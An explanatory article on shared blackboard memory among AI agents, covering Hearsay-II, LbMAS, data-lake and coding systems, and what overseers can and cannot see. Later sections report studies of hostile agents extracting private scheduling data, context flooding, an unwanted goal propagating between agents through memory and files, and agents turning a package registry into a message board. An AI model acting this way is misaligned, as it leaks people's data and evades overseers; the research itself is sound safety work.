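# Shared Blackboard Memory Among AI Agents: Oversight and the Spread of Errors

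## What is a shared blackboard for AI agents?

A shared blackboard is a common store of information that several AI agents use to coordinate their work. Each agent reads what the others have written there and adds its own findings, so the agents don't have to message one another. Speech-recognition researchers devised the arrangement in the 1970s. Teams of agents built on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now use common stores to write software and simulate medical consultations. In 2026 it emerged that some agents had set up message boards of their own.

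### Agents and their context

An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop. It reads input, calls a tool such as a web search or a command line, reads the result, and continues until it finishes the task or runs out of time. *Beyond Self-Talk* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how such agents communicate, divides an agent into a model with memory, an interface that turns text, images or sound into input for the model, and a set of actions. Short-term memory holds the current conversation, while long-term memory holds material from earlier sessions.

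The model works only from its training and its context, the text it is given to produce its next output. A note in a store has no effect on an agent until something copies it into that agent's context. Retrieval does this by selecting entries, the individual items written to the store. A store may hold ten thousand entries, of which five enter a given agent's context.

Language models also hallucinate, meaning that they produce statements with no basis in fact or in their input, usually in the same assured tone as their true statements. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants text in material that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows the text as an instruction. This works because the model receives instructions and data as one stream of text. Chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. Developers usually keep it out of the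 shared store, so the other agents see an agent's conclusions but not the reasoning behind them.

### Hearsay-II and the classical design

The first blackboard system was Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding program that was developed between 1971 and 1976, according to Nii (1986), in *The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures*. A team at Carnegie Mellon University built it, mostly with money from the US defence research agency DARPA. The program had to interpret spoken questions, with a vocabulary of 1,011 words, about a collection of computer science abstracts.

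Speech is ambiguous at every level. A listener who cannot distinguish "till" from "tell", or "rings" from "brings", has four possible phrases to choose from. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) describes a three-part design that kept competing guesses side by side until there was enough evidence to choose between them.

The blackboard was a database divided into levels, from segments of sound through syllables and words to phrases. Each entry was a hypothesis with a label, such as the word "flying", the part of the recording it covered, and a credibility rating from 0 to 100. Links connected a hypothesis to the ones that had led to it.

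The knowledge sources were independent programs, each with one kind of expertise. One proposed words from syllables, another tested whether a string of words fitted the grammar, and a third predicted which words could come next. Each had a condition and an action, and became eligible to run when a change on the board met its condition. Knowledge sources didn't call each other and interacted only through what they wrote on the board.

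Many programs were usually eligible to act at once, so a scheduler estimated how useful each waiting action would be and ran the most promising one. This scheduler is the blackboard system's control unit, which reads the board and chooses which program acts next.

Erman and colleagues trace how the system recognized one spoken question, "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" From the sound alone, the word-proposing program put 90 words on the board, of which four were right. "Any" and "Feigenbaum" were missing. Another program joined likely neighbours and produced four fragments. Two were correct, "are" at the beginning of the sentence and "and Feldman" at the end. Working forward from "are", the prediction program listed 292 words that the grammar allowed next, and a check against the sound ruled out 277 of them. Among the rest, the wrong word "Reddy" scored 85 and the right word "any" scored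 only 65. Working backward from "and Feldman", the same programs found "Feigenbaum" and then "by". At step 25, a program that was attaching "any" to the front of "by Feigenbaum and Feldman" detected that the fragment beginning with "are" also ended in "any", and merged the two into the whole sentence.

Either fragment could have grown into the whole sentence one word at a time, so an error in extending one would not necessarily have stopped the system from finding the sentence. Merging the two saved several steps. The board let programs that never called one another build on each other's correct guesses, but it also let them build on wrong ones. In the same run, the system kept looking for a better sentence, and because the wrong phrase "are Reddy" had a high rating, other programs extended it to "are Reddy cited" and then to "are Reddy cited by", which were also wrong. About 80 percent of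 merged phrases were correct with this grammar, but Erman and colleagues put the figure at about 35 percent for more complex grammars.

The system's performance depended heavily on its control unit, the scheduler. In one experiment, the team compared the system with a version that ran every eligible program in no particular order. With the scheduler, the system got at least one word wrong in 29 percent of sentences, compared with 48 percent without it, and used less than half the processing time. The team also found that passing guesses on immediately hurt performance at the lower levels, where ratings were too inaccurate to guide the search. The correct word ranked on average between fourth and fifth among some twenty competitors. In the final version, the low-level programs finished each level before work on the next one began.

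Hearsay-II interpreted about 90 percent of its test sentences correctly. HARPY, which came from the same DARPA effort and stored all its knowledge in a single network, was faster and more accurate on the same test data. Hearsay-II's design still outlasted HARPY's. The Hearsay-II team had argued that their design would suit problems that needed more varied kinds of knowledge.

Later writers turned it into a general method. Corkill (1991), in *Blackboard Systems*, asks the reader to imagine human specialists seated around a large blackboard, each waiting until the work on the board allows them to contribute. A manager decides whose turn it is without needing the specialists' expertise, because each specialist estimates how valuable their contribution would be and how much effort it would take. An earlier system, Barbara Hayes-Roth's BB1 (1985), went further by having the control unit itself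 work through a blackboard, and it could change strategy when progress stalled.

Corkill says a blackboard system needs closely interacting knowledge sources and a separate control mechanism, so programs that only communicate through a global database do not qualify. Much of what developers of language-model agents call a blackboard today would not meet this definition. "Shared store" is the safer general term for any memory, file space or board that several agents can read and write, with "blackboard" reserved for a shared store that has a control mechanism.

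### The forms a shared store takes today

Early teams of language-model agents mostly had no shared blackboard. Each agent kept a private memory and sent messages to the others. According to *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), this led to duplicated work, fragmented context and heavy message traffic as teams and tasks grew. Developers then added shared memories that every agent could access. Direct messages are still the norm in published research, and in a table of more than sixty systems, Yan and colleagues mark only six as using a blackboard.

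With a direct message, the sender decides who receives it, and the text enters the context of that recipient. With a shared store the writer does not choose the readers. The entry stays where it is, and an agent that joins the task a week later can still find it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the difference into a formula for what agent *i* has in its context at time *t*:

contextᵢ(t) = R(Mᵢ, qᵢ) ∪ R(M_shared, qᵢ)

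Here Mᵢ is the agent's private memory, M_shared is the shared memory, qᵢ is the agent's current query, and R is retrieval. The context is what R retrieves from the two memories together. Other agents' writing enters through M_shared, and the formula includes no step for checking it.

The simplest shared store is a message log, a running list of posts that all agents can read. Yan and colleagues give the example of MetaGPT, in which agents with different roles in a software team post status updates, code and solutions to problems in one place. A message log keeps events in order, which helps a reader reconstruct what each agent had read before it wrote a post, but the log grows with every post and soon becomes too long for a model to use well.

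A searchable vector memory lets agents use a long blackboard without reading all of it. Software converts each entry into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then compares an agent's query with the stored vectors and returns the closest matches. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026) describes this as a common way to build shared memory. Which agents see an entry therefore depends on a similarity score that neither the writer nor the reader sets. The Memory Sharing system works this way, with a pool of prompts and the answers agents gave to them. Surveys differ on how freely it shares. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) cites it as a case of uncontrolled pooling, while *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) reports that a language model scores each pair before it enters the pool.

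Coding agents often share files instead. They may work in one code repository, where each agent sees the others' changes, and many of them read standing instruction files with names such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) counts these files among the things people mean by "agent memory". Each new agent that opens the project reads them as guidance on how to behave, so they continue to affect agents' behavior, unlike a message that is read once. If a team uses version-control software, it also records every change to the files and the account that made it.

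The form closest to Hearsay-II is a structured state object. This is a single record that agents fill in and update, with named fields for things like the plan, the open questions and the test results. Agents can see the current state of the task without reading the conversation that led to it. When two agents write to the same field, their entries can conflict. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists several remedies, including replacing the earlier entry with the latest one, which is simple but loses the earlier information, and keeping every version so that agents can look up any of them. Keeping every version also helps anyone who later wants to know what the field contained when an agent acted on it.

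These forms overlap in practice. *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (2026) contrasts a single common pool with separate memories that agents synchronise selectively, and places most real systems between the two, with private working memory and a few shared items. Small design decisions have large effects on which agents read what. In *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for how agent systems handle information from several users, an agent with private memory summarises what it has seen in a note that only it can read. With shared memory, the notes go into one store and the software adds the store's contents to every agent's context, so agents don't have to look anything up and can't avoid reading the notes.

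### One record, many readers

The literature includes claims that a common store lets an overseer see the agents' state and that it exposes every agent to every other agent's faults. An overseer is the person or monitoring system responsible for checking what the agents do. Whether a team gets better results by using a common store is a separate question.

A shared blackboard can make agents easier to oversee by keeping their communication in one place. Ten agents that exchange messages in pairs have 45 possible channels between them, and an overseer who wants the whole picture must collect the traffic from each. If the agents work only through a common store, there is one record to check. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* reports that in some systems every entry also carries its provenance, a fixed note of which agent wrote it, what resources that agent used and when.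 An auditor can use this to trace a claim back to its origin. However, Corkill treats each knowledge source in the classical design as a black box whose inner workings nobody outside can see. The reasoning behind a contribution therefore stayed off the board, much as an agent's chain of thought does now.

A shared blackboard can also spread an error to more agents than a direct message would. If ten agents use it, one agent's false entry can reach the other nine. Erman and colleagues list as an advantage of Hearsay-II that a change to a shared partial result carries through to everything built on it, which saves each program from solving the same subproblem again. Mistaken changes carry through in the same way. When the agents are language models, someone can also plant an instruction in an entry, and Yan and colleagues warn that blackboard systems need protection against misinformation and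 malicious input.

*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) names four ways in which shared memory fails: entries reach agents that should not have them, outdated entries keep circulating, contradictions persist, and the record of where an entry came from gets lost. Without that record, neither an agent nor the overseer can tell another agent's verified result from text by an unknown source.

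A shared blackboard can both help oversight and spread errors because the overseer and the agents all read the same record. Splitting the store into private memories to contain false entries also gives the overseer more places to look. Corrections spread the same way errors do, so an overseer who finds a false entry early can correct it for every agent that has yet to read it. But agents don't have to wait for the overseer's check, so they may act on a false entry before it is corrected.

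## How do agents work through a shared blackboard, and does it improve their results?

Language-model agents that share a blackboard usually work in rounds. In each round, a control unit picks some of the agents, which read the board and add to it. In tests on models from 2024, this raised average scores by one to three points over the same model reasoning alone. It helped more when the answer was in a collection of files too large for one agent to read. A November 2026 comparison that accounted for how much computation each team used found no reliable gain from a blackboard on hard science questions that every agent could see in full.

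### One round in LbMAS

*Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (Han and Zhang, 2025) presents LbMAS as the first blackboard system made of language-model agents. Han and Zhang regard MetaGPT's earlier message pool as an aid for storing knowledge. In LbMAS, agents communicate only through the board. They have no memory of their own, so an agent can see what it wrote in earlier rounds only by reading the board.

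A run starts when a language model reads a question and names one to three kinds of expert who could help answer it. The software creates an agent for each kind, alongside five agents that are part of every run: a planner, a critic, a conflict-resolver, a cleaner and a decider. The software randomly assigns each agent one of two models, Llama-3.1-70b or Qwen-2.5-72b.

The control unit is another language model. Each round, it receives the question, a description of every agent and the current contents of the board, and names the agents that should act. Each chosen agent gets its role and the whole public board as its prompt, and the software adds the agent's output to the board. In Han and Zhang's algorithm this happens after every turn, so the second agent in a round reads what the first one wrote. Entries carry no credibility ratings like those in Hearsay-II, so an agent has to judge them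 from their wording.

The experts propose solutions, and the planner breaks a hard question into smaller ones. The critic points out any message it considers wrong and explains why. The conflict-resolver looks for messages that contradict each other and names the agents that wrote them. Those agents can then debate the contradiction in a part of the blackboard that the other agents don't see, and afterwards each writes a new message on the public board. The cleaner picks out useless or redundant messages, and the software deletes them.

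The decider judges whether the board holds enough to answer the question. If it does, the decider gives the answer and the run ends. Otherwise the run continues, up to a limit of four rounds in the main experiments. Han and Zhang also built a way to finish without the decider, in which every agent gives an answer based on the board and the software scores each answer by its similarity to the others:

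V(aᵢ) = Σ sim(aᵢ, aⱼ), summed over all j ≠ i

Here aᵢ is agent i's answer and sim measures how alike two answers are. The answer with the highest V wins, so this is a majority vote that allows for differences in wording.

### Three agents and one wrong entry

A made-up example shows how the roles deal with a mistake. A team with an arithmetic expert, a critic and a decider has to work out how many lamps a shop has left. The shop starts with 240 lamps and sells 35 percent of them in the first week and a quarter of the rest in the second. It therefore sells 84 lamps, then 39 of the remaining 156, which leaves 117.

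In round one, the control unit picks the expert, which misreads "a quarter of the rest" as a quarter of 240 and writes that the shop sold 84 lamps and then 60, leaving 96. In round two, the control unit picks the critic, which reads the entry and objects that the quarter applies to the 156 lamps left after the first 84 were sold. In round three, the expert acts again. It doesn't remember its first attempt, so it reads its own entry and the objection as it would read any other agent's, and writes 117. In round four, the decider reads all three entries and answers 117.

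The correction depended on the order of turns. If the control unit had picked the decider in round two, the run would probably have ended with 96, because the decider is prompted to judge whether the board holds enough for an answer, not to check the entries. The critic could also have missed the mistake, especially if it ran on the same model as the expert and misread the sentence in the same way. A vote might not have helped either. All three agents would have read the same board before voting, so their agreement on 96 would have been weak evidence that it was right.

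A wrong figure stays on the board even after the critic correctly objects to it. The critic's prompt requires it to write down which message is wrong, so 96 may now appear twice, and every later agent reads both entries until the cleaner removes them. Han and Zhang scored final answers but didn't measure how often the critic caught a wrong entry. Later test environments such as Terrarium let researchers deliberately put bad entries on a board.

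### What LbMAS gained

Han and Zhang tested the system on six sets of questions covering general knowledge, science, dates and mathematics. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three of them and the average over all six. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, MATH has 500 competition problems, and GSM8K has school-level word problems. ChatEval, in which agents debate, was the best of the other multi-agent systems in this comparison.

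| System | GPQA-Diamond | MATH | GSM8K | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama alone, step by step | 35.35 | 62.20 | 94.84 | 74.60 |
| Qwen alone, step by step | 44.94 | 76.40 | 94.46 | 80.09 |
| ChatEval | 51.26 | 70.20 | 94.46 | 80.56 |
| LbMAS, both models | 54.04 | 72.80 | 94.46 | 81.68 |
| LbMAS, Llama only | 50.50 | 58.40 | 92.57 | 77.40 |
| LbMAS, Qwen only | 47.47 | 78.60 | 96.05 | 81.33 |

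LbMAS has the best average, but its lead over ChatEval is only about one point. It beat ChatEval by almost three points on GPQA-Diamond, a difference of five or six questions.

On MATH, the mixed team scored 72.8, while Qwen alone scored 76.4. Han and Zhang attribute this to Llama's weaker mathematics. An all-Qwen team scored 78.6, beating Qwen alone, but an all-Llama team scored below a single Llama. A shared board therefore doesn't guarantee that the team will settle on the better model's answer, because agents running on the weaker model also write to the board and every agent reads what they write.

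Comparing each model with a team of only its own copies gives a cleaner measure of what the team adds. The average gain over the six sets was 1.2 points for Qwen and 2.8 for Llama. Most of Llama's gain came from GPQA-Diamond, where its score rose by 15 points.

The teams also used far more text than a single answer needs. On MATH, LbMAS used about 4.7 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, or roughly 9,400 per problem. More than three quarters of these were input, since each agent reads the whole board every time it acts. LbMAS used fewer tokens than ChatEval, which used 5.5 million, but another debate system, MultiPersona, used only 2.2 million and scored 65.8. Han and Zhang compared token use only among multi-agent systems, so their results can't show whether a single model would have done as well with the same number of tokens, for example by answering several times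 and taking a vote.

The control unit mainly reduced token use. When Han and Zhang removed it and let each agent decide for itself whether to respond, accuracy changed by about half a point or less on the three datasets they tried, but token use rose to between 3 and 4.5 times its former level. In Hearsay-II, by contrast, the scheduler had reduced errors as well as processing time. Longer discussions didn't reliably help. When the limit went from four rounds to eight, the score rose from 72.6 to 74.8 on MATH but fell from 54.0 to 51.0 on GPQA-Diamond.

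### Posting requests for volunteers

LbMAS gives every agent the same question and the same board. *LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (Salemi, Parmar and colleagues, October 2025) describes a system that instead uses a board to find out which agent has the right information. It is designed to answer questions from a data lake, a large and loosely organised collection of files, without being told which files matter.

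Before any question arrives, a language model groups the files by name. Each group gets its own file agent, which opens some or all of the files and notes how they are laid out and how to process them. A separate search agent can look things up on the web.

A main agent then works on the question in at most ten steps. It can plan, reason, run code, ask for help or give its final program. To ask for help, it posts a request on the blackboard, describing the data it needs but not naming a recipient. Every helper reads the request and decides whether it can help. In one example, three of eight helpers replied, each with the location of its files, code to load them and advice on cleaning the data. Together, their replies covered all the files the question required.

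Salemi and colleagues have the helpers reply on a separate board that only the main agent can read, so that the helpers don't influence one another. If one helper makes a false claim about its files, the others don't see it, though the main agent may still act on it. Each helper also decides for itself whether to act, so the system has no control unit like the one in LbMAS.

The main comparison was with a version in which the main agent assigned tasks to helpers by name. Both versions used the same kinds of helper and the same procedure, so the difference in results can be attributed fairly directly to posting requests instead of assigning them. Across three benchmarks, posting requests had a relative gain of 13 to 57 percent over the best competing system, depending on the model.

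The 57 percent relative gain comes from the weakest model, Qwen3-Coder, whose average score rose from 5.03 to 7.90 percent, leaving most questions unanswered. The other three models had relative gains of 14 to 19 percent. Claude 4 Opus, for instance, went from 27.63 to 31.43 percent. Gains were largest where there were the most files to search. On a set of astronomy questions with 1,556 files, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score more than doubled, from 8.47 to 17.95 percent.

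Main agents often don't know what their helpers know, which is the problem this design addresses. On one biomedical question, the main agent in the assigning version used a general protein measure from the wrong spreadsheet and answered 74. With requests on a board, the system found the spreadsheet with the score the question was about and correctly answered 60. But on legal and wildfire questions, the assigning version located the right files more accurately than volunteering did. The board also cost 1.8 times as much per question, although it took about as long.

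### Control by search or in a fixed order

Other recent systems keep the shared board but don't use a language model as the control unit. *ARIADNE* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for programming contests that explores many draft programs as branches of a tree. A search algorithm picks the next branch to work on by weighing how well each branch's drafts have scored against how little the system has explored it.

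ARIADNE's board has four parts, which hold the problem's requirements, the competing strategies, the tests that earlier drafts failed, and possible repairs. If a draft fails on some input, agents working on other branches can test their own drafts on it. A recorded failure is easier to trust than a claim in prose, because an agent can run the program again and see whether it fails.

ARIADNE solved an average of 29.72 percent of problems with a single submitted program across four models and four benchmarks, compared with 17.67 percent for the best rival system. The two systems differ in their search method, agents and board, so this comparison doesn't isolate what the board contributed. When Wei and colleagues replaced ARIADNE's search method with a simple search that always took the best-looking next step, its score on one benchmark fell from 46.67 to 36.36 percent, still above the 26.06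 percent of the best rival using the same model.

The simplest way to control when agents act is to fix their order. *AgentsCAD* (2026) describes a tool that checks designs for 3D-printed parts, in which agents take turns reading and writing a single shared record. Ordinary code first flags possible overhangs. A Claude model then reasons about them, and if it finds no problem, the tool skips the agents that would modify the part and verify the change. Neither of the tool's two language models is given information about the other, so a developer can replace one without changing the other. A fixed order also makes it easy to work out what an agent could have read before it acted.

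### Newer models and equal budgets

Models have improved a great deal since Han and Zhang tested LbMAS, which scored 54 percent on GPQA-Diamond using models of about 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). In *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026), four agents sharing a blackboard scored 90.9 percent using Qwen3.8-27B, a model less than half that size. But they didn't reliably beat a single agent running on the same model.

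Their study was designed to separate the benefit of working together from the benefit of using more computation. They converted a team's output into the number of independent agents it would pay for:

n_B = k / c₁

where k is the number of tokens the team wrote and c₁ is the average number that one agent writes when it works alone. They then compared the team's accuracy with three results, each harder to beat than the one before in most cases: one agent's accuracy, the accuracy of a majority vote among n_B independent agents, and the chance that at least one of those agents is right. If each agent has probability p of answering a given question correctly, that chance is

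T(n_B) = 1 − E[(1 − p)^n_B]

where E is the average over all questions. No method that merely selects one of the independent answers can do better than this, even if it always recognises the correct one. A team that does better must have found answers through what its members told each other.

On GPQA-Diamond, the blackboard cost as much to run as 4.2 independent agents and failed even the easiest of these comparisons. Every agent already had the whole question, so messages mostly repeated what the other agents knew. The agents were also copies of one model and tended to make the same mistakes. He et al. tested another blackboard system, DeLM, with a smaller model on six benchmarks, and it never did better than a majority vote that cost the same to run. A blackboard beat the vote on four benchmarks when a larger model reviewed the agents' answers and chose among them, but the larger model's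 own ability may explain much of the gain.

Agents have more to tell each other when they hold different facts. He and colleagues tested this with HiddenBench, a set of 65 decisions. In each decision, the facts that all four agents share point to a wrong option, and the agents can identify the correct one only by combining what each of them knows separately.

Agents using the blackboard got 36.9 percent of these decisions right. When agents passed on their own facts instead, they got 95.9 percent right and used fewer tokens. On the blackboard, agents posted conclusions drawn from part of the evidence, and the others adopted those conclusions instead of asking for the facts they lacked. Agents using the blackboard did beat a majority vote of agents working separately, but that was easy because most of those agents chose the wrong option.

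The agents in this experiment drew premature conclusions from what they had, and those conclusions spread through the board, even though nobody had planted a false entry. In a variant where agents attached comments to the facts they shared, accuracy was 88.1 percent, and in one case an argument misled an agent that already had every fact.

The content of the entries therefore matters at least as much as having a board. He and colleagues also describe a blackboard that accepts only facts. They group it with the other methods in which agents exchange evidence and report that every method in that group beat T(n_B) on HiddenBench.

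Dividing the reading among agents also helps. A study by He and colleagues tested teams on a collection of documents too large for one agent to read in full. When the agents organised themselves, they opened many of the same documents and scored 20 percent. When three agents each read a share and a fourth combined their findings, the team scored 93 percent. This fits the results of Salemi and colleagues, whose file agents also handle separate files.

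### Shared repositories and very large teams

Coding agents can end up with a blackboard that nobody planned. *An Accidental Blackboard* (Edwards-Alexander, 2026) describes an exercise at the consultancy Thoughtworks, where ten engineers and their agents spent four days building a system that helps airlines handle disruptions. All the agents worked in one code repository. They wrote plans tied to numbered sections of a common specification and stored the plans alongside the code.

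Automatic checks kept failing, so the engineers told the agents to commit their changes continually and keep up with everyone else's. Updates to their plans went out with the code, so the agents began to see each other's progress. One agent was writing a component that judged whether a recovery plan was valid, while another wrote the search that would depend on it. When one marked a line of its plan as in progress, the other left that line alone. When the work was done, the second agent could read notes on how the first had done it. The engineers noticed this and began using it, for instance by telling an agent to watch the repository and integrate another component when it arrived.

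The arrangement ended when frequent commits overloaded the system that tested each change. The engineers went back to sharing larger, finished pieces of work, and the agents lost their steady supply of updates. Edwards-Alexander concludes that agents need a channel separate from the code repository and has begun building one. By Corkill's definition, the repository was a shared store rather than a full blackboard, because no control unit chose who acted next. The account also covers only one team and has no comparison group, so it can't show how much time the coordination saved.

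The largest research runs use far more agents. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI used 10,000 agents in its work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), groups of agents tried different approaches, and OpenAI's AI coding tool Codex then consolidated each group's most useful insights into follow-up prompts. In LbMAS, by contrast, each agent reads the whole board. Agents that receive a follow-up prompt see only what Codex has selected and rewritten, so an error in its summary could reach them even if the original work was sound.

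Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's figures that the agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens while solving the problem. That is around 48,000 tokens per message, so most of what the agents wrote was probably their own working and not communication. Reading the messages alone, at one a minute without a break, would take a person about five years.

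### Deleted entries and private spaces

The cleaner in LbMAS can delete messages, which affects what an overseer can inspect even on a small board. Han and Zhang tried a version in which the cleaner marked redundant messages but left them in place, and accuracy fell by 0.8 points on general knowledge, 0.5 on GPQA-Diamond and 1.6 on MATH. These differences are small, but together with the tokens saved, they give a developer a reason to let the cleaner delete.

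In the lamp example, the cleaner could remove both the entry with 96 and the critic's objection once the expert had written 117. The final board would then show the correct answer but no sign of the mistake. If the cleaner wrongly judged the objection redundant and removed only that, 96 would stand unchallenged, and an overseer who saw only the final board couldn't tell that the critic had caught the error. A developer can keep copies of deleted entries for overseers while still leaving them out of the agents' prompts to keep those short.

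The other choice is to give agents private spaces. Suppose one expert answers 96, another answers 117, which is correct, and the conflict-resolver sends them to a private space to discuss it. Both return with 96. The rest of the team now sees two experts in agreement but can't read the argument that changed the second expert's mind. An overseer can read it only if the developer records the private space as well as the public board.

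Separate spaces can also keep mistakes from spreading. In the data-discovery system, helpers can't read each other's answers on the reply board, so one helper's mistake isn't passed to the others through it. An overseer of that system has to collect both boards and match each reply to its request.

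## What can an overseer learn from a shared store, and what stays hidden?

An overseer who has every version of a shared store can see what each agent wrote and often work out what it could have read. The store doesn't show why an agent wrote an entry or which earlier entries influenced it, and agents may also communicate outside it. Even with full logs of failed runs, the best method in an October 2026 comparison found the exact step that caused the failure only about half the time on the original benchmark for this task. A store that everyone reads can also expose private information to the wrong people.

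### The argument for transparency

If agents can communicate only through one store, a complete history of that store lets an overseer read every exchange, work out what an agent had read before it acted, and trace a result to the entries it came from. In the lamp example, the overseer would see the mistake and its correction, while a customer would see only the final answer.

Agents' internal exchanges often contain problems that don't appear in their final answers. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested agents on 1,000 scenarios involving private data, using models from the GPT-4o generation. When agents worked in teams, 27.2 percent of runs had a final output with sensitive data that the task didn't require. The figure rose to 68.9 percent when the researchers also checked the agents' messages and shared memory, so someone who read only the outputs would have missed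 a leak in 41.7 percent of runs. In one healthcare workflow, a scheduling agent returned an ordinary appointment confirmation, but its message to another agent contained the patient's full medical record.

An overseer can easily reconstruct what an agent read in LbMAS, because each agent receives the whole board. In systems that use retrieval and private memories, the overseer also needs the agent's private memory, its query and a list of the entries retrieved.

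An overseer may want to replay a run by giving an agent the same context and watching what it does. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the agent may act differently the second time. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair method that removes unwanted information and replays the steps that followed. This method works only if the software behaves identically each time or the developers fix its random choices. Effects outside the system, such as an email an agent has already sent, need separate handling.

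### Influence, reasoning and other channels

Suppose an overseer of the lamp team wants to know whether the critic's objection changed the expert's answer. The board shows that the expert wrote 117 after the objection appeared, but the expert may have reread the question and found the mistake by itself. To find out, the overseer could run the expert's turn many times with and without the objection and compare how often it writes 117:

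influence of e = P(117 | board) − P(117 | board without e)

Here e is the objection and P is the probability that the expert writes 117. If the expert writes 117 in 90 percent of runs with the objection and 30 percent without it, the objection's influence is 0.6.

This test can underestimate an entry's influence when another entry contains the same information. If the overseer removed the entry with 96 to measure its effect on the decider, the decider could still pick up the wrong figure from the critic's objection, which also mentions 96.

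The shared store usually omits the agents' chains of thought, which could help explain their decisions. El Yagoubi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Green and colleagues, which found that reasoning models often include sensitive user data in their reasoning even when the final output looks safe. An overseer who reads only the store's entries would miss that data. Recording the reasoning would help, although it may not include everything that affected a model's answer.

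The argument for transparency also assumes that agents have no other way to communicate. In the AgentLeak tests, shared memory contained a leak in 46.7 percent of runs, and direct messages contained one in 68.8 percent. An overseer who read only the shared memory would have missed a leak in about 22 percent of runs.

Closing a channel may lead agents to use another one. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) used prompts to give an agent an unwanted goal that it couldn't yet carry out, then tested whether a later agent with an ordinary prompt would pick up the goal and act on it. This happened in 71 percent of runs when the agents had a persistent memory. When the researchers removed the memory tool, agents wrote the goal to files instead, and a later agent still acted on it in 11 percent of runs. Agents can also use less obvious channels than files.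 At OpenAI in 2026, they turned a software package registry into a message board.

### Terrarium

*Terrarium* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) is a testbed that uses blackboards so that researchers can inspect how agents cooperate and how attacks affect them. The agents are given tasks such as scheduling meetings, where each has private preferences but all are supposed to work towards the best overall schedule. Researchers can calculate the best and worst possible scores, so they can measure how much damage an attack does.

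The testbed has several blackboards. A graph links each decision, such as the time of a meeting, to the parts of the overall score that depend on it, and the software uses the graph to assign agents to boards. Putting all the agents on one board could fill an agent's context with irrelevant conversations. The boards are append-only, so agents can read and add entries but not change or delete them. Agents plan on the boards for a limited number of steps and then act, such as by booking a time slot.

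Nakamura and colleagues attacked a team of ten scheduling agents running on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025. In the privacy attack, one agent gave another some private information, and a hostile agent then tried to extract it. The agent holding the information revealed it despite a prompt that prohibited sharing private details about others. A language model that compared its answers with the original information rated them 100 percent accurate.

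The project's web page, *Revisiting the Blackboard for Multi-Agent Safety, Privacy, and Security Studies* (Nakamura and colleagues, 2025), gives an example in which a hostile agent named Charlie asks Bob who else he is meeting and when, supposedly to help choose a time. Bob replies with Alice's preferred times and the building where Alice has a meeting. An overseer who reads this exchange can identify the leak, but only after Charlie has the information. Charlie's question also looks much like an ordinary one about scheduling.

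Another attack filled the agents' contexts with so much text that the system returned an error in all 30 runs. The attack cost only a fraction as much as the scheduling task. If the overseer is a language model that reads the same boards, this attack could overload it too.

Attempts to make the agents choose worse schedules had much less effect. The table gives the agents' average scores, rescaled to run from the worst possible schedule to the best.

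| Condition | Score |
|---|---|
| No attack | 81.8 |
| One hostile agent in the team | 81.7 |
| Outsider poisons communication once | 80.8 |
| Outsider poisons it twice | 80.6 |
| Outsider poisons it three times | 79.1 |

The largest drop was 2.7 points, while scores within each condition varied by roughly five to ten points. A drop of 0.1 points doesn't support Nakamura and colleagues' claim that "a single adversarial agent is sufficient to misalign the entire system", and their own discussion of the results calls the effect of these attacks relatively weak. The scores suggest that repeated poisoning does more harm than a single attempt, but they come from one small model on one task, so they are little evidence of how today's leading models would respond.

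The researchers also knew each agent's private data and could calculate the best schedule, so they could recognise a leak or a bad decision. Most overseers lack this information and could miss both when reading the same boards.

### Tracing a failure to its source

Recording who wrote an entry is easier than tracing a failure to its source. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* reports that, in tests of one shared memory system, the provenance records gave the correct writer throughout all 50 chains of linked entries. But the agent that wrote a wrong answer may have copied it from another agent, which may have relied on a bad search result.

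Researchers call the task of finding the original mistake failure attribution. They look for the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed:

t* = min{t : correcting step t turns the failure into a success}

Researchers report how often a method finds the agent behind a failure and how often it finds the exact step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that finding the agent is an easier test. An agent may act many times in a run, so a method can blame the right agent for the wrong action.

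Zhang and colleagues introduced the Who&When benchmark for this task in 2025. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes it as 184 failed runs from two multi-agent systems that used GPT-4o, each labeled with its decisive error. Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of using a language model to find the error: reading the whole log at once, checking one step at a time, and binary search, which repeatedly narrows the log to the half that seems to contain the error.

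*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches with newer ones. Its own method first works out how the steps depend on each other. Some connections are easy to find, such as the one between a tool request and its result. For others, a language model has to infer that a later step used something from an earlier one. The method then looks for suspicious steps, traces where their information came from and what it affected, and has a language model choose the decisive error.

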